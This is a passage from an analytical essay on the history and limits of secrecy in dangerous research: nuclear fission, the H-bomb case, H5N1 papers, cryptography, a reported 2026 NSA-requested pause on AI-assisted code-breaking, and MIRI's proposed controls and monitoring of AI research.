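Historians have usually treated the secrecy around Fermi's graphite measurement as the great success of this censorship. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg concluded that it absorbs too many to be used as a moderator. Germany turned to heavy water and never got enough. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

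Park, Herzele and Koeth doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), which compares the wartime figures with modern ones. The figures, in millibarns, measure how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron. A German theorist had calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if the value was below 7.8. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best graphite that German industry made in quantity. After subtracting what he thought the impurities absorbed, he got 7.5 for carbon itself, too close to the limit to be useful.

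The graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe measured impurities in the graphite's ash, but most of the boron had escaped from it. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported the boron within months. By its review of the project in February 1942, the German army knew about the impurity but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The Americans had almost ruled out graphite as well. They succeeded because an oil company in Pennsylvania happened to make exceptionally pure coke, the raw material for graphite. German manufacturers had lost their imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and the steel industry badly needed coke of any kind.

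Knowing Fermi's secret number would have helped the Germans little. His value for pure carbon, 3.0 millibarns, was exactly what Werner Heisenberg had predicted in a report to the German army in 1939. Fermi probably got it through errors that happened to cancel, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 and the modern figure is about 3.2. Publication in 1940 would have supported Heisenberg's prediction with an experiment, and might have led Bothe to suspect his sample a year earlier, but it would not have given Germany cleaner coke. Park and colleagues make a strong case that Germany's main obstacle was material. The silence also hurt the Allies, because British reactor scientists did not know the result either and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

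### Flerov's letter

Breit's committee could keep papers out of the journals, but readers could notice that they were missing. Flerov, who had co-discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces when he came across recent foreign journals in 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union resume its own research.

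His letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. More than a year before, another Soviet physicist had proposed military use of atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the Kremlin's change of mind to spies, who reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archivist's note to a letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, attributes the small programme Stalin began in the winter of 1942–43 to both the scientists' urging and the intelligence reports. So the secrecy that worked fairly well against Germany failed against the Soviet Union.

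A more careful censor would have had well-known nuclear physicists keep publishing dull papers. It would be harder to hide secret research this way now, because anyone with a database of papers can search for authors who have stopped publishing.

### Born secret

Congress made the wartime controls permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless officials expressly release it. Unlike other government secrets, Restricted Data is classified without an official having to decide to classify it. Under this "born secret" doctrine, even a private citizen's idea for a bomb is classified from the moment he or she thinks of it. This was why the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed clearances.

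The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 Act, kept the doctrine, and in 1979 the government tried to enforce it against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no access to secret documents, had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print his article to show how little the secrecy protected. According to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, the editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check the technical passages, and the government sued to stop publication. Its lawyers argued that it made no difference whether Morland had done the work himself. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, they said Congress wanted such information "classified at birth" so that officials could assess it before it spread.

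Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, blocked the magazine's article on 9 March. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom for a time, whereas a mistaken ruling in its favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". This argument rests entirely on preventing an irreversible disaster, and it would justify censoring almost anything if the judge is told only that such a disaster is possible.

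The secret came out during the lawsuit. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, describes how physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing the published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen interested in nuclear weapons, gave his own account of the secret in a letter to another senator. A newspaper in Madison, the magazine's home town, printed Hansen's letter in full on 16 September, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government dropped the case and the appeal court lifted the ban, which had lasted six months and nineteen days according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Morland's article appeared in November.

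Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the Constitution lets Congress make a citizen's own work secret. The 1954 Act is still in force, and Warren's opinion remains the main precedent. The ban achieved little. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found the principle in 1951, and by 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, possibly with help from one another's secrets. Nobody has shown that any country built one from Morland's article, and any country that wanted to would first have needed a fission bomb.

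### Two papers on bird flu

The biologists' best-known attempt at secrecy took place in peacetime and concerned research on the H5N1 strain of bird flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, independently produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The teams wanted to know whether such a virus could arise in nature and what signs health officials should look for.

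Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September, before any security reviewer had read the paper. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never recommended withholding results before, and it could not forbid publication. The journals agreed to wait if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

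The US government did not find a way to limit the flu research to approved readers. Since 1985 its policy had treated federally funded basic research as either classified or free to publish, and freedom-of-information and export laws impeded sharing it with only a selected group. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the attendees, mostly flu researchers, favoured full publication after a delay.

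On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions showed that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. Members had also heard confidential briefings on the risks and on the possible benefits for surveillance, and a majority decided that the papers would not immediately help anyone to do harm. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The board had no way to restrict access to the papers, so it had to choose between publishing everything and suppressing work that hundreds of people already knew about.

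The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in the United States, because European export rules cover technical information about dangerous pathogens as well as samples of them. He objected that the rules exempt basic research and that the demand amounted to censorship, but he applied, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside two years later on procedural grounds, which left open whether a scientist needs permission to publish, just as the *Progressive* case had left the government's claim unresolved.

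In January 2012, flu researchers had agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss them, but the moratorium lasted a year. Kawaoka's paper came out in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, six months after the board had first recommended cutting material from it. The dispute gave governments time to write rules, but it also made the two papers famous. In 2013 a team in Harbin, China, reported related viruses that spread between guinea pigs, so American and Dutch censorship would not have kept this line of work secret for long.

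### From hiding results to stopping experiments

American policy has since moved towards preventing risky experiments rather than keeping their results secret. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for "gain-of-function" research (work that gives a pathogen new abilities) that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017, the health department replaced the pause with a stricter review of experiments that might create pandemic pathogens.

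A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement more than fourteen months later, on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent easier to transmit, harder to treat or able to infect new hosts. The outcomes also include recreating an extinct pathogen, and a footnote adds mirror organisms. Unlike the 2012 policy, the new policy is not limited to a list of agents.

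Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal might meet the definition. A single national body will review doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of declarations that a project raises no concern. Anyone whose work unexpectedly produces a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

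For people worried about ideas, the policy's exemptions matter more than its list. It exempts research done purely on a computer, including the design of new agents, unless the research involves a country or organisation that the government has named as a concern. It also doesn't cover laboratories that receive no federal money. Journals remain free to decide for themselves, with only a suggestion that editors "could consider" stricter review. Fourteen years after the bird flu dispute, the United States still has no established way to release a dangerous paper to only some readers.

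The old suspension stays in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days for the guidance, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* accordingly reported a planned start in mid-November. But the policy text allows 180 days, or until mid-January 2027.

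Scientists disagree about whether the new wording will cover the right experiments. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks it could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears that the policy will discourage research on infectious disease in general. Both complaints follow from dropping the list of agents. A list would miss an experiment like the Australian one on mousepox, but researchers could use it to tell in advance whether the rules covered their work.

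### Why some secrets lasted

The table compares the main cases, with the hydrogen bomb included because its secret had a law behind it.

| Result | Who asked for silence | How long it held | Who else found it | What the delay was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | Szilard and a few fellow refugees | A few weeks, and never in Paris | Groups in Paris, New York and Leningrad, almost together | Nothing |
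| Graphite and plutonium, 1940 | Szilard, then Breit's committee | About five years in public, much less against Soviet spies | German and British physicists predicted plutonium the same year | Probably little against Germany, which lacked pure graphite |
| Hydrogen bomb principle, 1951 | The US government, by law | 28 years in public | Four other states by 1968 | At most some years' lead over rival states |
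| Airborne H5N1, 2011 | A US advisory board | Six months, for the details only | Two teams at once, and related work in China by 2013 | Time to write rules |

Small numbers helped physicists keep results secret in 1940, when nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office and Breit could reach everyone who mattered by post. But the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, employed well over 100,000 people and still kept its work from the public and from Germany. It did so by telling most of its workers very little, and a university department that did the same would no longer be open.

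The shared enemy seems to have mattered more. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier but now felt that America was "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then chasing the defeated French army. The physicists had learned nothing new about the danger of fission that would explain the change. The flu researchers of 2011 had no common human enemy, and many of them thought openness was the best defence against the natural virus. A shared enemy also gives scientists a reason to keep a secret only from that enemy. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, was a refugee from the Nazis and had no wish to help Germany.

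All of these secrets left a public trace. Joliot read a false news report, Flerov noticed missing articles, Morland used sources on open shelves, and Fouchier had already given his talk. A trace is most damaging when little work remains to replicate the result. Knowing that America was building a bomb removed the Soviet Union's doubts, but the country still had to build reactors and find uranium, and its first test came seven years after Flerov's letter. Because replication took so much work, even a poorly kept secret caused a useful delay. Ideas that need only pencil and paper, as in cryptography, don't have this protection.

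These cases probably make secrecy look weaker than it is, because historians learn about a secret when somebody breaks it or a government releases it. They cannot count the results that a scientist thought dangerous and never mentioned. But nobody can show that such silence prevented anything, since the scientists who kept quiet could not know whether someone else was about to make the same discovery.

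## Can a government halt a line of mathematics? The case of cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Banks, phones, software updates, armies and spies all depend on it. Anyone who learns how to break a widely used cipher needs only computers to use that knowledge, and doesn't have to build a reactor or grow a virus. Since the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has tried several times to control what researchers outside the agency discover.

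### How long the secrets lasted

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, argued that they didn't need to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973.

In the general form of the method, the receiver picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and another number *e*. The sender raises the message *m* to the power *e*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. The receiver raises that remainder to a secret power *d*, chosen so that *ed* leaves 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and divides by *n* again. The remainder is the original message. With *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, the message 2 becomes 8, and 8^27 divided by 55 leaves 2. Anyone can encrypt, but working out *d* means splitting *n* into its primes,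 and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when *n* is hundreds of digits long.

GCHQ kept this secret, along with a method that Malcolm Williamson found in 1974 for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and the key-agreement method in 1976. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found Cocks's method, which now carries their initials, RSA. GCHQ admitted only in December 1997, weeks after Ellis died, that it had made these discoveries first.

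Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. It attacks a cipher by tracking how small differences between two messages carry through to the coded versions. IBM's engineers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard, and the NSA already knew. The engineers built the cipher to resist the attack but, after talks with the NSA, didn't explain their design choices. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique in 1990.

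| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | Stanford, 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT, 1977 | 4 years |
| Key agreement over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | Stanford, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM by 1974, the NSA earlier | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years |

The number of people working on each problem probably explains most of the difference. Computer networks gave academics a reason to want public-key encryption, whereas hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies and a few companies was trying to break ciphers in the 1970s. The long secrecy also hurt other cipher designers. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which differential cryptanalysis broke easily. The NSA had used the same mathematics to strengthen an American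 standard while keeping it secret for use against other countries' ciphers. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that publishing would have reduced America's advantage over other countries.

### The first attempt at control

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that its members might break arms-export law by discussing cryptography at international meetings. After taking legal advice, Hellman presented two papers at a symposium that October while the students who had helped write them stood beside him. He spoke in their place because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better survive a long court case. Rivest's group stopped mailing their RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it, then resumed a few months later. The NSA said Meyer had acted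 on his own, and the government prosecuted nobody.

The following spring the NSA had the patent office issue two secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government suppress inventions submitted for a patent. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. The inventors could have faced two years in prison for disclosing their work. Davida's chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew Davida's order within weeks and Nicolai's that October.

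Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, but the field kept growing. Offering funding worked no better. When Adleman learned in 1980 that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research in place of the National Science Foundation, he refused the money, fearing that secrecy would follow.

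By the 1990s the dispute had moved to software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of a cipher he had invented, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeal panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. Meanwhile, supporters of the encryption program PGP had found that the rules covered disks but not printed books, so they exported its code on paper and volunteers abroad scanned it.

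All these disputes were mainly about encryption itself, which the government feared because it wanted to read other people's messages. In 2026 it worried instead about new ways to break the encryption that its own citizens and agencies use. An attack loses most of its value once its targets have switched to something else, so secrecy about it has a natural end date. Secrecy about encryption never had one, because a good cipher stays useful for as long as people run it.

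### What the AI companies found

AI-assisted code-breaking began as openly published research. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

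In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that the HAWK attack is very easy to check. The attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Experts still have to check subtler attacks, like the one on AES. Someone who rediscovers a practical attack on a cipher will quickly know that it works, whereas Aum Shinrikyo never learned that its bacteria were harmless.

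The companies kept their next discoveries secret. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the methods must be replaced. Replacements exist because cryptographers have spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break RSA and similar methods. The US standards agency, NIST, published the first "post-quantum" standards in 2024, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect those standards.

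On 2 December the NSA warned that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat. The same day, in a joint statement with two other government offices, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, though they confused many people, because cryptographers call a method broken when somebody finds an attack noticeably faster than the best one known, even if the new attack is still far too slow to use.

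Elliptic-curve cryptography, along with RSA, secures most websites. The best published attack on a common type of curve takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 11 trillion years. Even after a major breakthrough that cut the work to 2^100 steps, the same machine would need 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

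Officials did not name the affected methods, but people began to guess within two days. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of classified networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The security researcher Soghoian collected the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, had heard from a trusted source that one such curve was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense.

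Neither guess is confirmed, but anyone hoping to rediscover the attack now has an idea where to start. According to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026), Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 per cent of its value. The warning was an attention hazard, but the government could hardly avoid it, since few organisations would replace their encryption quickly without being told that something was wrong with it.

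### Did the companies stop?

The NSA's request to pause came to light gradually, and the accounts differ. VandeHei reports that in private conversations over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. According to Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it.

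In their statement two days later, the companies neither announced a pause nor denied one. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They promised stronger safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks. They added that American laboratories were not the only ones, and cited the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

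Reuters reported on 6 December that all three companies had paused, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said that Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Wheatley, summarizing the Reuters story, places the order to halt in the week before, which doesn't fit a pause that began in October.

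Most likely, the NSA made its request in the autumn, and Anthropic stopped in October, Google in November and OpenAI by the end of November. The joint statement is consistent with this, since companies that keep even their internal models from developing attacks have given up much of the research in question. It is unclear how complete the pause is. Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards on 30 November, well after its reported pause. Either that work was finished before the pause began or the pause did not cover it.

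Reuters also reported that the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Its sources did not make clear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

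### What a delay is worth

Delaying the discovery of fission by a few years might have changed a war, but delaying the discovery of an attack on a cipher helps only if people use the time to replace the cipher. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the data will be exposed.

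The sum includes *x* because an attacker can record coded messages today and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, replacing the encryption takes five, and an attack arrives in eight. Every record sent under the old system during those five years will then be exposed while it is still sensitive. If secrecy or a research pause delays the attack by four years, records sent in the first two years will no longer be sensitive when it arrives, but those sent in the other three will be.

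Delay protects digital signatures more fully. A signature proves, for example, that a software update came from the manufacturer. Someone who learns to forge one type of signature in year eight gains little if every device stopped accepting that type in year five. But some devices will never stop accepting it. The NSA notes that manufacturers build certain signature checks into hardware, where they may be impossible to update, so those devices may accept the old type for as long as they are used.

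Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Governments' deadlines run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*. On 3 December, NIST (2026) urged organisations to move faster and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. Soghoian warns that a rushed change will cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. A few quiet months would therefore help even the organisations that have already started, by giving them time to test the new systems before relying on them.

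### The case against slowing research

The NSA has not publicly explained why it wanted a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on cracking encryption. This is a serious reason, because a pause would leave fewer discoveries to steal, and the companies are responsible for their own security.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports holding back details of dangerous findings while defenders prepare. But she opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products,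 though most academic cryptographers would make the same argument without that interest.

Her case is very strong when applied to the new standards. In 2022 two Belgian mathematicians broke SIKE, a post-quantum method that had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process, in about an hour on a single processor core. If they had waited ten years, banks might have been using it by then. Anthropic's attack on HAWK was useful for the same reason. If a pause covers the new methods, the whole internet could replace encryption that has known weaknesses with methods whose flaws nobody has found yet.

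There is less to gain from more research on methods that everyone is about to abandon. Defenders already know they need to hurry to replace elliptic curves. A better attack on those curves could help them decide what to replace first, but it would also be worth stealing. A sensible restriction would therefore cover research on old methods but not new ones, though Reuters' description of Google's standstill suggests that the actual pause is broader.

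The NSA is also an awkward choice of guardian, because it attacks codes as well as defending them. Soghoian complained to Reuters, as Wheatley reports, that outsiders can't tell which role drives its decisions. He asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Outsiders can't know that either, but the question is reasonable because the agency kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for 16 years. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. A right to see research first would give the NSA a steady supply of such attacks before anyone else could defend against them.

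### Easier or harder than in 1977

In 1977 a cryptographer needed little more than a desk, and the NSA faced independent professors at many universities. The discoveries of 2026 came from unreleased models at a few companies that need enormous computing power and want to stay on good terms with the US government. The NSA could reach most of the people who mattered with three conversations, much as Gregory Breit reached the fission researchers through the journals in 1940. It apparently needed no court order. The doubts that the judges in Bernstein's case raised about licensing speech hardly apply when a company agrees to be silent.

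Clearances would be harder to impose than a pause. The companies employ many foreign researchers, who would have to stop work or get exemptions. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results, as could happen to a physicist under the "born secret" doctrine. Soghoian told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and he expects foreign companies to carry on with the research that Americans can't do.

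Some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones, according to the Reuters story in Geo News. Anthropic may have stopped in early October. If the 90-day lag applied to cryptography, a Chinese company could match the American models of that time by early January. The estimate concerns general ability, so the gap in code-breaking could be much wider or narrower. The American companies have kept improving their models in other ways, and could probably catch up quickly if they resumed. Until then, they would not know which attacks their rivals had found, and could not warn anyone.

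Control gets harder still once models this capable are free to download, because users can run them privately and train away their safeguards. A few dozen academics took between two and six years to rediscover GCHQ's secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found their weaknesses within months, and a model can try many more approaches than a person can. A six-month pause might hold long enough for the two companies to finish replacing their own encryption, but a pause lasting until 2035 seems unlikely.

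## What would a ban on dangerous AI research have to watch?

The NSA could slow research on code-breaking by talking to three companies. A government that wanted to stop people finding better ways to train AI would have to watch a much larger field, including academics who need only a few chips. The most detailed plan for this is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet.

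### Why chip limits would wear out

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think these limits would fail without research restrictions.

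One reason is the steady improvement in algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips has to fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to start checking home computers a year or two after that. A December 2025 analysis on MIRI's blog suggested that the cost of catching up with existing models might fall much faster, by 60-fold a year, which would bring the limit down to one chip in eight months.

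Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give inspectors time to lower the limits, but a jump might not. Somebody might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less compute, and limits based on today's methods would then offer no protection.

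### What the draft forbids

The draft covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over many sites or otherwise evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
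- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort this work into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "Controlled" research and let the division review it, and prevent "Banned" research. The division could extend the rules to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they began to look capable of producing superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical body that includes the division could move the boundary immediately for up to 30 days.

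The prohibition would apply to anyone who conducts, funds, hosts, supervises, teaches or publishes banned research, supplies it with controlled tools or chips, or helps others to collaborate on it. Scher and colleagues made the list this long to stop people from evading the ban by dividing a project between countries. Their example is a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third.

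The draft allows research on particular applications as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Its examples are medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could let some projects exceed the compute limits.

For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check the code against a list of approved techniques. This avoids the need for a list of dangerous ideas, which would itself reveal them. Inspectors also wouldn't have to understand why an unfamiliar method was dangerous, since its presence would be enough reason to stop the run and ask where it came from. But the check would miss smaller runs. Training the original Transformer took less than a four-hundredth of the threshold compute, and the work might well have passed as applied research on translation.

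### How inspectors would check

Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in fields close to the restricted topics, explain the rules to them and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on something close to them. A researcher in France could therefore face questions from both governments, possibly with a French official present. They could also track where such people worked, and place American and Chinese auditors inside organisations that had once done AI research or whose current work was hard to tell apart from it.

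A friendlier precedent for tracking employment is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work, and somebody would have to offer them other jobs before a secret project recruited them.

The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them reporting. It does not promise them money. Scher and colleagues mention payment only in their notes, as an option that some governments might see as bribing citizens to betray their country. Scher is more favourable to payment in a follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's practice of giving informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.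 The commission has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a secret government project pays no fines, so the coalition would have to fund the reward itself.

The follow-up lists 28 measures, some of them much more intrusive. AI systems could read all the code in a high-risk company and report only suspected violations to inspectors. Researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit results before publication and work in secure rooms without their own phones. Police could run sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Scher includes lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists haven't established their reliability for screening staff. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects, and automated review to be more useful inside organisations that have declared themselves.

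Someone could also stumble on a forbidden method while doing permitted work. National agencies would provide a secure way to report such discoveries and pass the reports to the Research Controls division. This is one of the weakest parts of the draft, because every member country has a representative in that division and the technical body has to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A researcher who reported a cheap route to superintelligence would be giving it to the two governments best able to use it. Full sharing makes sense for chip inventories, where each side wants proof that the other isn't cheating, but for an idea that fits on a page, the draft would need an exception that let officials confirm a report without circulating its contents.

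### How many people to watch

Scher and colleagues think the task is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that hundreds of people are critical to it, citing an Amazon research chief who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. They also estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. That figure is roughly double the 2,708 contributors named in six companies' publications, to allow for firms such as Anthropic and xAI that don't give enough detail.

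The number of people to monitor depends on how broad the monitoring is. The table assumes that each person has one interview a year, that an interviewer can do 200 a year, and that one in a hundred innocent people comes under suspicion.

| Group | People | Interviewers needed | Innocent people suspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to frontier work | Hundreds (500 assumed) | 3 | 5 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 25 | 50 |
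| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies and their suppliers | 1 million | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions (10 million assumed) | 50,000 | 100,000 |

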